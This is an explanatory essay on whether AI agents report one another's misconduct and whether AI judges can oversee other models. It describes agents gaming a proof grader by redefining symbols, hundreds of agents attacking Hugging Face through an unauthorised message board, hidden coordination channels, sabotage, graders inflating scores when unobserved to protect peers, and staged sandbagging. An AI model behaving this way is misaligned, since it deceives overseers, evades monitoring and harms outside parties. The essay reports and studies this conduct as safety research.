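This argument is a good reason not to condemn a system just because its inbox is empty. But deterrence depends on what potential offenders believe. A dummy camera may fool a burglar, but Martin has worked beside Ana for years and has a fair idea of whether she would report him. Monitoring that exists only for show is therefore more convincing to outsiders than to the people it is supposed to deter. At Malmstrom, more than a third of the crew members took part in the cheating despite constant inspection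 and a duty to report, so deterrence can't explain the silence there.

### How to find out

Random audits of silent groups could help settle the question. If misconduct is present in 10% of groups and the chain works 18% of the time, an audit of 200 silent groups should find it in about 17. If watching deters almost everyone, the auditors should find almost none. But auditors have to look where misconduct leaves traces. At Malmstrom that meant officers' phones, which investigators can't search at random. When a reporter asked why Wilson had not gone beyond questioning at the other bases, he replied that "everybody has rights".

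Planted tests, like Rahman's secret orders to shirk, measure whether the watchers would report. If they report none of 20 planted cases, their true reporting rate is unlikely to be above 14%. These tests are unreliable if the people being tested control them. The US Energy Department's inspector general found in 2004 that the company guarding the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee had for years told its guards in advance which buildings mock attacks would target. Guards also reportedly disabled the sensors that recorded when they had been shot. The company earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that realistic tests are hard to run because they can endanger the testers or compromise safety. A university could plant a bad spreadsheet quite safely, but one from a stranger would not show whether Ana would report a friend.

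Failed tests don't rule out deterrence. Martin may behave well because he wrongly believes Ana would report him. To find out, a university could choose half its laboratories at random, tell them somebody will compare their data with the original records, and later audit both halves. Less misconduct in the warned half would be good evidence that watching deters, even if nobody ever made a report.

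Anonymous surveys are cheaper, and they can reveal how many people know about misconduct they haven't reported. If being watched deters misconduct, few people should know of any. If many do and the integrity officer has heard nothing, the failure is in reporting. The 60.2% figure from Malmstrom suggests that a survey in 2012 might have given the Air Force some warning, although the officers answered after the scandal broke, when it was easier to admit that others knew. A survey can't verify the answers people give, and it wouldn't have helped with Fuchs, because his colleagues knew of nothing to report.

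When witnesses' own messages survive, as they did on the phones at Malmstrom and after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators don't have to rely on people's memories.

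## What did AI agents do when they could see one another cheat?

A developer can save an AI agent's every action and message, and often the reasoning it writes before acting. Researchers can therefore find out whether an agent noticed misconduct, how it interpreted it and whether it told anyone, which nobody could do with Stapel's colleagues. In one case from 2026, about a quarter of the agents protested when others cheated. In another that year, hundreds of agents joined an attack on a company, and none told a human.

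### A hundred mathematicians

According to tbreak, a technology news site, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved ones. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions, but each had its own mathematical persona. The researchers told the agents they were peers at a scientific conference.

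The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library that stored every proof the automatic grader accepted. They could also send complaints through a channel they believed led to the organisers. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to get round the checks would earn no credit.

The grader was less thorough than this warning implied. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The grader checked that each file ran without errors, contained no forbidden commands and left the problem's text unchanged, but it did not check what the symbols meant. After 57 minutes, when the agents had legitimately solved 37 problems, one of them discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. A student could similarly "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5 by first defining "5" to mean four.

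Agents used fake proofs to clear the other 34 problems in the next 27 minutes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the trick spread through the library, where agents went to learn from good proofs, found fake ones and copied the method.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups, which Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, describes.

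| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Worked on real proofs until the problems ran out |

The converts had understandable reasons for giving in. Each problem closed permanently once any agent's proof was accepted, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and then lose it to another agent's fake proof. One convert tried to beat the cheats with real proofs and gave up after they repeatedly finished first. Another saw fake proofs pass and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

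Nobody had asked the whistleblowers to police the others. One, prover-beta, audited the library, messaged three peers to say that they had been swindled, filed formal complaints and went on strike until the organisers restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed in a private test that the trick worked but did not use it. It posted a public warning, sent in a report that named the method, and quit. Others asked the organisers to strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Even some of the agents that had taken up the trick sent in technical reports on the flaw they were exploiting.

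Thirty-eight of the 100 agents knew about the trick, and 24 of them (63%) protested. That is close to the two-thirds of doctors who said they had reported an unfit colleague, and higher than the figure of about 40% among Wells's scientists. But at most 63% made a formal report, because the researchers also counted agents that only warned their peers or stopped work.

The agents' complaints made no difference. The researchers read them only after the run was over, so *a*, the chance that somebody would act on a report, was zero. The agents themselves could not challenge a proof, remove a fake from the library or penalise a cheat. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", and they recommend graduated sanctions like those Ostrom found in long-lived villages.

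A person reading the complaints would have had to act quickly, because the fakes used up about 1.26 problems a minute. If the first complaint had arrived after ten minutes and somebody had frozen the contest five minutes later, about 15 of the 34 problems would have been left. A check as slow as OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which takes about half an hour, would have come too late to save any. Such a delay hardly matters in a mathematics contest, because the organisers can cancel the credit the next day.

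The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same split appeared in independent repeat runs, but neither gives the number of runs or how much the shares varied, so the exact figure of 24% deserves little weight. One whistleblower guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems to test whether agents would cheat. If other agents suspected the same, they may have behaved better than they would in ordinary work.

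### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began to look for ways to cheat. While looking, they noticed other agents running alongside them and found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone.

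Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

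OpenAI's agents were mainly looking for clues to how their work would be scored, rather than for the answers, and they hoped to find those clues on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject data they had obtained improperly. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, some agents cheated once they concluded that nobody was enforcing the rule.

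When the attack began on 11 July, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The agents seem to have known they were doing something wrong. METR read samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and found that agents often acknowledged doing something unintended. It saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside its scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

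Objections were rare and mostly mild. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had stolen. In one case, an objection did stop a peer. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (deceiving a person to get access), and the first dropped it. METR thinks the agent that objected probably also took part in the attack.

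An AI model searched all of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human, or thought about it. It found between three and six that had thought about it, less than half of one per cent, and none that had tried. One decided that reporting some exposed login details was not its task, much as 30 of the doctors had said that reporting a colleague was not their responsibility. Others said they had no way to reach anyone outside, but they did not look for one. One agent found a private key in some records and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board, where it would reach other agents rather than a human.

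METR noticed almost no free-riding among the agents, contrary to what the economics of teams would suggest. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters pressed others to volunteer. This solidarity helped the swarm achieve things no single agent could have, and it can't have encouraged any agent to report the swarm.

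METR's evidence has gaps. AI models did most of the reading of the transcripts, and agents had faked small parts of about 7% of them. METR saw only small tests of such faking but could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut the agents off.

### Why did one group protest and the other join in?

The two cases differ in several ways at once.

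| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | About 1,200 on the message board |
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mainly an unreleased internal model, also GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Communication | Channels the researchers provided | A board that OpenAI had not authorised |
| Who gained from a cheat | The agent that submitted first | Any agent with an impossible task |
| Where to complain | A channel that nobody read during the run | None that the agents found |
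| Reports to humans | Several formal complaints | None |

Nobody varied one of these features while holding the rest fixed, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes Google DeepMind's researchers, who argue that if developers deprive agents of legitimate ways to communicate, the agents will set up hidden ones. They would rather give agents attractive channels that humans can monitor. An earlier incident described by Clark supports their prediction about hidden channels. In June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although their task allowed them only to read the internet. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways round their restrictions.

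But secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents kept quiet. Their board was hidden from humans, but the agents could read it freely, so they saw the misconduct at least as clearly as the mathematicians did. An authorised channel probably helps because honest agents use it too and the agents know where to complain. An agent looking for help with cheating also probably wouldn't choose a monitored board if it could find a private one.

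Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find OpenAI's hidden board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

Selection this strong can make a mixed population look unanimous. Suppose 20,000 agents had the same mix as the mathematicians, with 14% willing to cheat and 24% willing to protest. If one in ten of the would-be cheats found the board, but only one in a thousand of the would-be protesters did, the board would have 280 cheats and about five protesters, even though the full population had 2,800 would-be cheats and 4,800 would-be protesters.

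Selection may not fully explain the cheating, because some agents had doubts and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to ignore those doubts. Anderson suggests that the agents may have used the swarm to justify what they were already doing. To separate selection from peer influence, researchers could put randomly chosen agents on a similar board in a sealed environment and count how many joined in.

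Training may also have played a part. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames its practice of training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which seems to have made them defer to other agents in general. This fits the transcripts, in which one agent facing an experiment likely to end its own run reasoned, "We should obey collective." An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents and found that 25 had joined the attack at least partly because another agent assigned them to it or because of a division of labour. METR had no time to check this analysis closely. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking requests.

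However, other developers' models can behave similarly. According to Anderson, AISI found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories across separate test runs, though this seems to have been less serious. Google DeepMind's agents all ran on one model, yet some cheated and others went on strike, so the model alone can't determine what an agent does.

The agents' goals may matter more. In the mathematics contest, a fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents working on it, so they had as much reason to complain as a farmer whose neighbour takes his water. For OpenAI's agents, however, a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and alerting a human would have taken that help away from all of them, including the agent that raised the alert. The *Avalon-M1* simulations also suggest that goals matter, since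 reports to the inspector-general collapsed as agents trained on collective rewards.

Selection and a shared goal are probably the best explanations, since either could produce near-unanimity by itself. Competition has drawbacks, though, because it turned the converts into cheats and gave the people who stuffed envelopes for a prize a reason to mark their rivals down. Google DeepMind could test the effect of competition by letting several agents earn credit for the same problem, then counting how many still protested.

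### Does a bad example spread?

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the same task and changed only what each agent heard about its peers. Each agent had to repair a real software fault, but one of the tests of the repair contained a contradiction, so no correct repair could pass it. The agent could get a pass only by editing the test, which its instructions forbade.

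Some agents received no information about other agents. Others read that "Agent-22" had edited the test and completed the task, and either that it was not penalised or that its edit had been blocked and reversed. Another group read a forged message in which a human appeared to authorise the edit.

The bad example had no visible effect on cheating. No agent edited the test in the 104 valid runs that mentioned Agent-22, or in the 46 that mentioned neither a peer nor a permission. However, the samples for each model are small. Only 17 of the runs with an unpunished peer used Sol. If Sol copied such a peer 16% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no copying in 17 runs.

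These agents resisted the forged permission less reliably than they resisted a peer's example. Sol edited the test in two of seven runs when it had a full set of programming tools, but in none of seven when its tools made editing more awkward. Gemini edited the test once and undid the change a step later, and Fable never edited it. Many of OpenAI's agents took instructions from agents that had made themselves coordinators, so they may have been responding to something closer to a claim of authority than to a peer's example.

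One sentence about a stranger also does little to reproduce the conditions on OpenAI's board, where hundreds of agents offered help, praise and work. Zhang's stricter instructions told agents not to treat a peer's behaviour as permission, which would have reduced the peer's influence, but agents without that instruction did not copy Agent-22 either. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Peers may influence one another through how they divide up work, even if a report of one peer's misconduct has little effect.

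Every agent in Zhang's experiment could refer the problem to a human, and the instructions strongly affected whether they did. Under the strict instructions, Fable referred it in every valid run. Another version told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. Under that version, Fable referred the problem in none of the seven runs without a peer or a forged permission, and in six of the 14 that mentioned Agent-22. Sol referred it in only eight of the 33 runs that mentioned Agent-22, across all versions of the instructions. These agents may have been reporting the contradictory test rather than the peer. A single word such as "stop" may be enough to make an agent quietly drop a problem it would otherwise have reported.

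Zhang also put agents into teams of three with a shared message board. The agents usually checked a teammate's claim against the code before acting on it. Teams with one agent from each model found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols. The mixed teams made 23 referrals to a human, while the all-Sol teams made ten, all of them complaints about a faulty tool in a single run. Fable did much of the mixed teams' reporting, so a swarm may benefit from a member that reports more readily, as well as from one that notices different faults.

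### A traitor in the team

AI agents can fail to stop a peer even when they dislike what it is doing. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment in which six agents, all running on a small OpenAI model, had to analyse random networks and write a scientific report. One agent coordinated, one audited the others' work, three ran simulations and one wrote up the results.

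In six of the 11 runs, the experimenter secretly instructed one agent to distort the study. The agent refused when asked directly to commit fraud, so the experimenter presented the distortions as "non-negotiable scientific standards" and warned it not to trust its colleagues. This resembles Rahman's proposal to test a watcher with a planted offence, except that the planted offender in these runs believed it was in the right.

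When the other agents detected a distortion, they always objected first. What happened next depended largely on the saboteur's job. In one run, the saboteur had to run a simulation, and the auditor found the problem in the code before there were any results. The coordinator made increasingly insistent demands for a correction, but the saboteur refused. The agent writing the report then left out the corrupted data, and the team submitted an incomplete study.

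When the saboteur did the analysis, it divided every measure by the logarithm of a network's size, for no good reason. The auditor complained that nobody had documented this step, then approved the results once the saboteur had documented it. The experimenter suspects that the auditor's instructions encouraged this. Michael Power described the same habit in human auditors.

In the worst case, the saboteur was the auditor. It used its authority to change the other agents' code, they changed it back, and it imposed its version again, at least six times in all. The corrupted version survived. A group that relies on one trusted checker is in serious trouble if that checker is the offender.

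The experiment had too few runs, all on one model, to show how often each outcome would occur. But it is evidence against the idea that agents simply go along with one another. The five honest agents were trying to produce a sound study, and they opposed the saboteur that was obstructing them. This fits the view that OpenAI's agents stayed loyal partly because they all had the same goal.

Agents that enforce their own standards can also do damage. In another run, the coordinator wrote a program that automatically reversed the saboteur's changes, the saboteur wrote one that reversed the coordinator's, and each then tried to outdo the other. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents slightly different goals for the same codebase. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to increasingly aggressive sabotage. Agents that can punish their peers will need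 limits on their powers and somebody to settle their disputes.

### Should agents be able to report outside their group?

An agent might report misconduct to staff at the company that runs it, or to a regulator, the police or a journalist. The staff already have a right to see what the company's agents are doing, so reporting to them doesn't breach confidentiality. A report to anyone else may reveal private information, and an agent that sends one has made a serious decision without asking a human.

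There is a good case for giving agents a way to report misconduct to the staff. They see messages that no human reads, and Google DeepMind's whistleblowers show that some will complain without being asked. An agent also has no salary or friendships to lose, so the fear that keeps Ana quiet should hold it back much less. OpenAI's agents seem to have been held back because they didn't regard reporting as their task and saw no way to do it. A developer could tell every agent that reporting serious misconduct is part of its job and give it a simple way to do so. Zhang's results suggest that such wording can matter a great deal, but nobody has tested whether these changes would have worked on agents that had already joined the swarm.

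*Whistleblowing and the machine* goes further and argues that agents should be able to report the company that made them. It proposes that an agent report first to the company's compliance office, then to an independent auditor, and then to a regulator. In an urgent case, the agent could skip the compliance office. An investigator would check that the agent had proper access to the information and that reliable records did not contradict its claim. The system would replace the agent's name with a pseudonym and log every attempt to look up the agent's identity.

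That protection is useful because a company can retrain an agent, even though it can't fire one in the ordinary sense. If managers find the reports inconvenient, they can train the next version to send fewer, and people outside the company might never find out.

One objection concerns privacy. *Whistleblowing and the machine* discusses a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot, and a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. Many people who would want the plot reported would be appalled by the call about the marijuana, and the paper favours very strong protection for the home. It also warns that criminals could exploit a reporting channel to extract confidential information, and that it is not yet settled in law who is liable when an agent wrongly discloses something. It considers reports about other agents the hardest kind to justify because it is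 unclear how much one agent knows about another, though the agents on OpenAI's message board knew a great deal about one another.

Agents can also accuse innocent peers. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which AI agents tried to identify saboteurs among themselves. Technical problems had made one agent, GPT-5, rather quiet, and the others grew suspicious. Another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrongly concluded that the blank spaces in a script by GPT-5 contained a hidden pattern. Every other agent accepted this, and they voted unanimously against GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. An investigator who received the same accusation from several agents might take it for strong evidence, even if most of them had only copied one agent's mistake.

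Reporting may also teach agents to hide their misbehaviour. Anderson warns that if developers add an AI monitor while still rewarding the bad behaviour, agents will be under pressure to misbehave more subtly or to collude against the monitor. An agent that expects its peers to report it has a similar reason to keep its plans off the shared board. Developers could reduce this risk by using reports to stop harm and repair the task, and by being careful about training the caught agents on them.

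On balance, developers should give agents a channel to staff who will read reports promptly and can pause the work. For now, agents should not contact regulators or journalists on their own initiative, because their accusations are too unreliable and a disclosure can't be undone. This leaves a gap when the company is the one misbehaving. An independent auditor with access to the same channel could help fill it, because the agent's reports would reach an outsider without the agent deciding to send them there.

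Some reports are much easier to check than others. Prover-rho named the flaw in its complaint, and anyone with the grader could have confirmed it in minutes. Checking a complaint that another agent intends to deceive its users might require reading millions of words of transcript.

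## Can one AI model be relied on to judge another?

Developers and investigators already have AI models do much of that reading, so an agent's report may have no effect unless one model can judge another fairly well.

An AI judge can wrongly clear an agent for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Suppose a human reviewer, Ana, wrongly approves Martin's analysis. She may have learned the same bad statistics he did, like the analysis because it resembles her own work, or want to save his job. If she shares his mistake, the university needs a reader with different training. If she is protecting him, the university could remove his name from the analysis before anyone reads it.

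### The same mistakes

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for this, which they call CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here *c_obs* is the share of questions on which two models agree, and *c_exp* is the share on which two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options,

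$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' chances of being right. The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, *κ* is about 0.57. Unrelated models score 0, and models that always agree score 1. (The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that both hesitate between A and B count as similar even if they end up choosing differently.)

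Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models' answers to two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one set of questions, where random wrong answers would match a third of the time, and 42% among 349 models on another set, where random wrong answers would match 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions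 that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Comparing the two models' answers to those questions would almost never have revealed an error.

Some of the trend may come from errors in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither study tested whether models overlook the same misconduct. To find out, researchers would have to plant examples of misconduct and compare which ones each model misses.

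A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly, so both get the other 20 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20, the judge marks 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct instead of 60. Now suppose a stronger model answers 90 correctly, including the judge's 80. The judge marks the ten extra correct answers as wrong. The judge and the stronger model both miss the remaining ten questions, and if they give the same wrong answer to six of them, the judge marks 86 of the stronger model's answers as correct. The real gap between the weaker and stronger models is 30 points, but the judge's marks show a gap of only 14.

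The judges in the study overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. This is a problem for a developer that wants to use an older, well-tested model to check a newer, more capable one.

Adding more judges may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges ought to agree about them. But when one model undervalues an applicant, the applicant can't count on the next model to correct the mistake.

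### Work like its own

Earlier research found that AI models give higher marks to their own output. Goel and colleagues found that using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this problem. They had nine judges mark written answers by 39 models without an answer key, so each judge had to rely on its own knowledge. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it more closely, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

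Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble the judges and also deserve higher scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's answers. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

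This looks like favouritism, but it could also come from shared mistakes. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer, whatever its style. Kim and colleagues' judges also overrated models from their own company, which could have either cause. Giving the judge the correct answers could separate the two. If it still marked wrong answers from similar models more leniently, shared mistakes could not be the reason.

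The distinction matters when a company uses its own model to audit its own agents. If the judge lacks knowledge, better reference material may fix the problem, but a judge biased toward familiar reasoning could excuse misconduct it has clearly detected. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

### Protecting another model

A judge may also recognize that an agent's work is bad and still give it a good mark. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a study in which computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models from American and Chinese developers. Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain and had to assess another AI agent. An honest assessment would lead to that agent's shutdown, and the model had no instructions to prevent this.

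*Peer preservation in LLMs*, which describes a separate attempt to repeat the study, explains the tasks in more detail. In one, the model had to grade a year of financial results from A to C. The figures showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 pieces of the agent's work, which the researchers had designed to fail. The model also saw a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten, which summed up how well it had worked with the agent in the past.

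All seven models protected their peers to some extent, sometimes by inflating scores. Gemini 3 Pro gave elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct and noted that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. In some runs, models graded accurately when they believed humans were watching but inflated scores when they believed nobody was. A developer that tests its judge openly could therefore get a misleadingly good result. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused to assess the other agent and argued that it deserved an appeal. An open refusal does much less harm to oversight than an inflated score, because a human knows that the review hasn't happened.

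Kahn gives no separate rate for inflated scores, and the second team's results suggest that any single figure would be unreliable. The second team ran five of the models 50 times in each condition. In most scenarios, models again did more to protect agents they had worked well with. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but some of the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers then reran Gemini 3 Flash and also got different numbers, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

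Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics think the results reflect the set-up more than the AI models, and suggest that the models may have recognised a simulation and played along. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." This is a fair answer about motive, since an inflated review misleads its reader whatever caused it, but it doesn't address the possibility that a model would behave differently in real work.

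The second team replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, the human got about as much protection as the AI agent. So the models don't seem to have a special loyalty to other AI systems. They may be reluctant to cause a drastic outcome, like the doctors who kept quiet because they thought a colleague's punishment would be excessive.

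If that is right, developers can fairly easily address the problem by removing the agent's name and history from the work and not telling the judge what a low score will lead to. Without that information, the judge has no reason to try to prevent a shutdown. But hiding it would not correct mistakes the two models share, since the judge makes those in its own answers too.

### How many flags for each real case?

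Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on MALT, a collection of METR's transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were also tested, but both refused to label the transcripts. They might have agreed under different instructions, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

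One kind of misbehaviour was reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. For example, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a programming contest. It noticed that it shared some code with the grader, and altered that code so that every submission would pass. All the auditors caught this. The other kind was sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. When allowed to flag 5% of innocent transcripts by mistake, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

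Most of the sandbagging was staged, usually by instructing a model to sabotage a task and then deleting those instructions from its written reasoning. An agent with its own reasons to hide its abilities might leave different traces, so the 80% figure may not hold outside the test.

Even if it does hold, false alarms are a problem when misconduct is rare, as they are with accusations against researchers. If *m* is now the share of transcripts with misconduct, and the auditor flags a share *h* of those and *k* of the innocent ones, then for each real case it catches a human has to read

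$$1 + \frac{(1-m)\,k}{m\,h}$$

flagged transcripts on average. The table uses *h* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.05 and assumes 10,000 transcripts.

| Share with misconduct | Real cases caught | False alarms | Flags to read per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 63 |

The first row is close to what happens in some tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI gave five models hacking tasks and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. An AI monitor detected the cheating and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. At rates like these, most of the auditor's flags would be correct. Serious misconduct is presumably much rarer in ordinary office work, so the last row may be closer. If a human needed ten minutes for each flag, reviewing all 508 would take about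 85 hours and turn up eight real cases.

Asking the flagged agents whether they cheated would not save the company much reading. In AISI's experiments, models that had cheated described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often presented it as permitted.

A second AI auditor could check the first one's flags, but this helps less if the two models make similar mistakes. Suppose misconduct occurs in 0.1% of transcripts and the second auditor confirms 80% of the real cases the first one caught. If the two auditors' errors are unrelated, the second also confirms 5% of the first one's 500 false alarms, and a human has to read about five flags per real case. If they misread transcripts in similar ways and the second confirms half of the false alarms, the human has to read 40 flags per real case. A developer should therefore measure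 how often two auditors wrongly accuse the same agents before relying on their agreement.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every offence, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share *F* of transcripts, then

$$m = \frac{F - k}{h - k}$$

So if the auditor flags 12.5% of transcripts, about 10% of all transcripts involve misconduct, and nobody has to identify which ones. This works well when misconduct is fairly common. But when the true rate is 0.1%, the auditor flags 5.075% of transcripts, nearly all of them by mistake. If the false-alarm rate were 4.9% rather than the assumed 5%, the auditor would flag slightly less than 5%, and the formula would give a negative amount of misconduct. Estimating very rare misconduct requires a much lower false-alarm rate, or human checks on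 a sample of the flagged transcripts.

### Depending on AI analysts

Few investigators have relied on AI models as heavily as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. In its report, METR calls its AI analysts "often-unreliable" and warns that they may have made mistakes nobody caught. One tool was particularly poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories in its counts.

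Hall and Thompson quote METR's more worrying observation that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its analysts, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An analyst that does this may accept an agent's excuse as an explanation. Some of the attackers were copies of the same model, so the analyst may have favoured reasoning that was familiar to it. But a model from another company might also adopt an agent's point of view after reading millions of words from one side, and METR's observation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. METR also acknowledged that it had no good protection against analysts that deliberately deceived it.

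These weaknesses affect some of METR's findings more than others. An AI model searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to alert a human, and found none. If it detected 80% of attempts, like the auditors in Hall and Thompson's test, it would have missed a single attempt one time in five, but all of three attempts less than 1% of the time, assuming its misses were independent. If it failed to recognise some unusual way of raising the alarm, it could have missed every attempt that used it.

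METR, an outside investigator, relied on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for much of its analytical power. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using AI models. It also needed OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text it could process from 40 million to 400 million word-pieces a minute. OpenAI did, and METR praised its cooperation. A less helpful company could slow an investigation considerably even if it handed over every document.

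Human readers can still add a lot if AI models pick out which transcripts to read. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that would sabotage their users' work. The automated auditor exposed only one. A human caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Forty-five reviewers and an arbiter

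A developer can have many agents review one another and a separate agent make the final decision, instead of relying on one judge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each finding was genuine and new.

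With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 while producing 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because roughly half of the flaws it found were in parts of the software that the independent agents had not been told to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparably effective per token in the parts that both searched.

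Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The group's agents may not have looked in the right places, or the reviewers or the arbiter may have wrongly rejected some flaws that an agent had found. The experiment compared two ways of organising a search, so it can't show how much the reviewing contributed.

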